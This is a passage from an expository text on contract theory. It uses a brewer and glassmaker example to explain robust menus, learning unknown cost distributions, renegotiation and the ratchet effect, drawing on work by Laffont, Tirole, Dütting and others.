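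The brewer may not need the full guarantee. Mishra and colleagues also consider an authority that accepts any menu with at least a given fraction of the highest guarantee. If a guarantee of 6 is enough, the floor falls to two truckloads and her expected payoff is 10.50, which is 0.17 below the best. A low floor reduces her payoff only slightly because it changes only the smallest orders, which bring her little.

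All three rules depend on the range of possible costs, which is itself a belief. If the cost could be as high as 10, the highest guaranteed payoff would be zero, the floor would disappear, and the guaranteed share would fall to a quarter. Only the regret menu would stay the same, because it already excludes the costliest types.

The authority may also fear that the brewer overrates the bottles. Suppose each truckload could be worth 2 less to the brewer than she thinks. The highest payoff she can guarantee herself is then 2, by buying two truckloads for 12 from every type. The usual menu with a floor of two truckloads no longer guarantees this, because a glassmaker with a cost of 2 would deliver eight truckloads for 33, and they might be worth only 32. In such cases the designer has to order less from types in the middle of the range, which lowers the rents of lower-cost types.

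When the firm sells to the public, the regulator can fix its price instead of its quantity. With a trusted prior, fixing the price is always better because sales then adjust to demand. With the worst-case test, both methods give the same guarantee, and Mishra and colleagues find that the better one depends on the prior. To protect buyers against high costs, the regulator has to cap the price, and the firm must then supply everything the public wants at that price, which can be more than the regulator wants to buy from a high-cost firm. Fixing the quantity is therefore better when the best policy under the prior has large markups, and fixing the price is better when demand is very uncertain.

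### Learning from new suppliers

A principal who deals with many agents can also correct her prior over time. Suppose the brewing company enters new towns every month and offers each new glassmaker the best menu for costs uniform on [2,6]. Each order reveals the glassmaker's cost. If costs are really uniform on [4,6], no order is larger than four truckloads. Under the company's prior, the chance of ten orders in a row that small is one in 1,024, so the company would soon notice its mistake.

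Refusals provide less information. If the company offers the menu for costs between 2 and 4 and half of the glassmakers refuse, it knows its range is too low, but not how high costs go. To find out, it has to offer better terms in some towns, and the low-cost glassmakers there get them too.

Learning is harder when the agent's effort is hidden as well. Bernasconi and colleagues study a principal who doesn't know the distribution of costs and meets a new agent in each of T rounds. She posts a contract, the agent chooses his action, and she sees the outcome. They give a method whose regret, the total shortfall compared with offering the best single contract in every round, grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the problem.

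The method again divides the possible costs into √T narrow bands. The company knows how an agent in each band would respond to any contract, so it could calculate any contract's expected payoff if it knew the chance that an agent belongs to each band. These chances are the only unknowns, and they are the same for every contract. Trying one contract therefore gives the company evidence about all the others, so it doesn't have to test each one separately.

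The average shortfall per agent falls like 1/T^(1/4), so the company needs 16 times as many agents to halve it. To find a contract within η of the best, the method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/η⁴, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the problem. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, 1/η⁴ is 10,000 for an error of 0.1.

These bounds assume that agents' costs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that payments have an upper limit, and that the principal knows which actions agents can take and how likely each outcome is after each action. They also assume that no narrow range of costs holds too much of the probability, because otherwise a small change in payments could switch many agents to another action. For the second bound, the principal must also know a limit on this concentration. The method takes too long to run on large problems, and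 Bernasconi and colleagues give reasons to think that no fast method could achieve such a bound.

If the principal can see the types of past agents, perhaps from audits, she needs much less data. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that about 1/ε² sampled types are enough to find a contract that pays a fixed share and comes within ε of the best such contract. For contracts with a separate, capped payment for each outcome, the number of samples needed also grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. If payments have no cap, no finite sample is enough, because a type too rare to appear in the sample can still cost the principal a great deal if a payment to it is large enough.

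Dütting and colleagues also compare learning about agents with learning about actions. A principal who sees only outcomes and doesn't know how likely each action is to produce them has regret of at least about T^(1−1/(m+2)), where T is the number of agents and m is the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, she would need about 4,000 times as many agents to halve her average shortfall. This holds even if all the agents are identical, so not knowing the prior is the smaller problem.

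### Why the menu needs commitment

New agents have no reason to hide their costs from a principal they won't meet again. But the model also assumes that she never renegotiates a contract.

Suppose the glassmaker's cost is 4 and he picks the option meant for him, four truckloads for 20. The brewer now knows his cost. Two more truckloads would be worth 10 to her and cost him 8, for a surplus of 2. She kept the order small to make it unattractive to glassmakers with lower costs, but he isn't one of them. Both would gain from replacing the contract with one for the larger order, and a court has no reason to stop them.

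The menu no longer works if glassmakers expect the brewer to always offer to buy the missing truckloads at the cost their choice reveals. A glassmaker with a cost of 3 is meant to deliver six truckloads for 27, which leaves him a profit of 9. If he picks four truckloads for 20 instead, she offers 8 for two more. He then delivers six truckloads for 28 and earns 10.

He can do even better by refusing everything on the menu. The brewer then concludes that his cost is 6 and offers him 24 for four truckloads, which earns him 12. Every type with a cost above 2 does best by refusing too, so she buys four truckloads for 24 from almost everyone and earns 8 instead of 10.67. A brewer who understood this would stop inferring a cost of 6 from a refusal, but then the choices from the menu would no longer reveal the costs on which it was built.

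### Learning from the same supplier

A similar problem arises if the brewer needs bottles both this year and next, and the glassmaker's cost stays the same. If the glassmaker reveals a cost of 3 this year, she will offer him 21 for seven truckloads next year, and he will earn nothing. If he claims 3.1, his profit this year falls only from 9 to 8.99. Next year she will offer him 3.1 for each of 6.9 truckloads, and he will earn 0.69.

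In centrally planned economies, planners revised a firm's targets after seeing its output. Managers knew that a good year would bring a more demanding scheme, so they produced less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in that setting.

The brewer might try to pay the glassmaker enough this year to make up for next year's loss. To stop a type with a cost of 3 from claiming 3.1, she must make the option meant for him worth at least 0.69 more to him this year than the option meant for the 3.1 type. But the 3.1 type could then take the better-paid option this year and refuse to deal with her next year. To keep both types from imitating each other, she must make their orders this year differ by at least 6.9 truckloads. She could do this for one pair of types,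 but not for a whole range of them.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a regulator who pays a firm for a project in each of two periods and can see the project's cost. They prove that if the firm's type can be any number in a range, no first-period payment scheme makes every type reveal itself. If the range is narrow, the best scheme treats many types nearly the same, even when the best one-period scheme would separate them all.

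With only two types, the principal can separate them, but must give up some profit to do so. Suppose the cost is 2 or 4 with equal odds, and the brewer values both years equally.

| What the brewer does | This year | Next year | Expected payoff over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the same menu twice | 8 truckloads for 24, or 4 for 16 | 8 for 24, or 4 for 16 | 40 |
| Learns the type this year and uses it next year | 9 for 36, or 3 for 12 | 8 for 16, or 6 for 24 | 38.5 |
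| Makes one offer to both types this year | 6 for 24 | 8 for 24, or 4 for 16 | 38 |

In the second row, the low-cost type could earn 6 this year by taking the small order and 12 next year by being mistaken for the other type, so the brewer has to leave him a profit of 18 this year. A payment that high would tempt the high-cost type to take the large order once and then leave. The brewer therefore raises the large order to nine truckloads, one more than is efficient, so that he would make no profit on it. Freixas and colleagues likewise find that a planner may choose a first-period scheme that would be poor for a single period, because it gets the firm to reveal its productivity.

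If the brewer could commit to a contract for both years, she would do best to offer the one-period menu twice and ignore what she had learned. Laffont and Tirole prove this for their regulator, but they doubt that principals can usually make such a promise. One government can't bind the next, and a firm may be unable to describe next year's work in this year's contract. They also quote a study of piece rates in which workers suspect that managers will cut the rate once output rises.

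The ratchet effect depends on the agent's cost staying the same. Laffont and Tirole report a result by Baron and Besanko for a regulator who can commit to a long-term contract with a firm whose cost changes independently each period. All the inefficiency occurs in the first period, because the firm knows no more when it signs than the regulator does about its later costs. Baron and Besanko also found that firms can reveal their costs without full commitment, provided that they have promised to stay and the regulator must treat them fairly.

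Dealing with many agents can also give the principal a reason to keep her promises. Suppose the glassmakers in the company's 400 towns reveal their costs one after another, and each can see how the company treated the ones before him. If it cuts the payments of those who have revealed a low cost, the rest will stop revealing theirs. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that the fear of losing this information can stop a principal from breaking her promises, which makes each agent more willing to reveal his type. The best contracts pay agents their rents early and distort the work of every type, including the most efficient. Depending on circumstances, the principal eventually learns either every agent's type or none. The paper considers only schemes in which agents reveal their types in sequence, and another scheme might earn the principal more.
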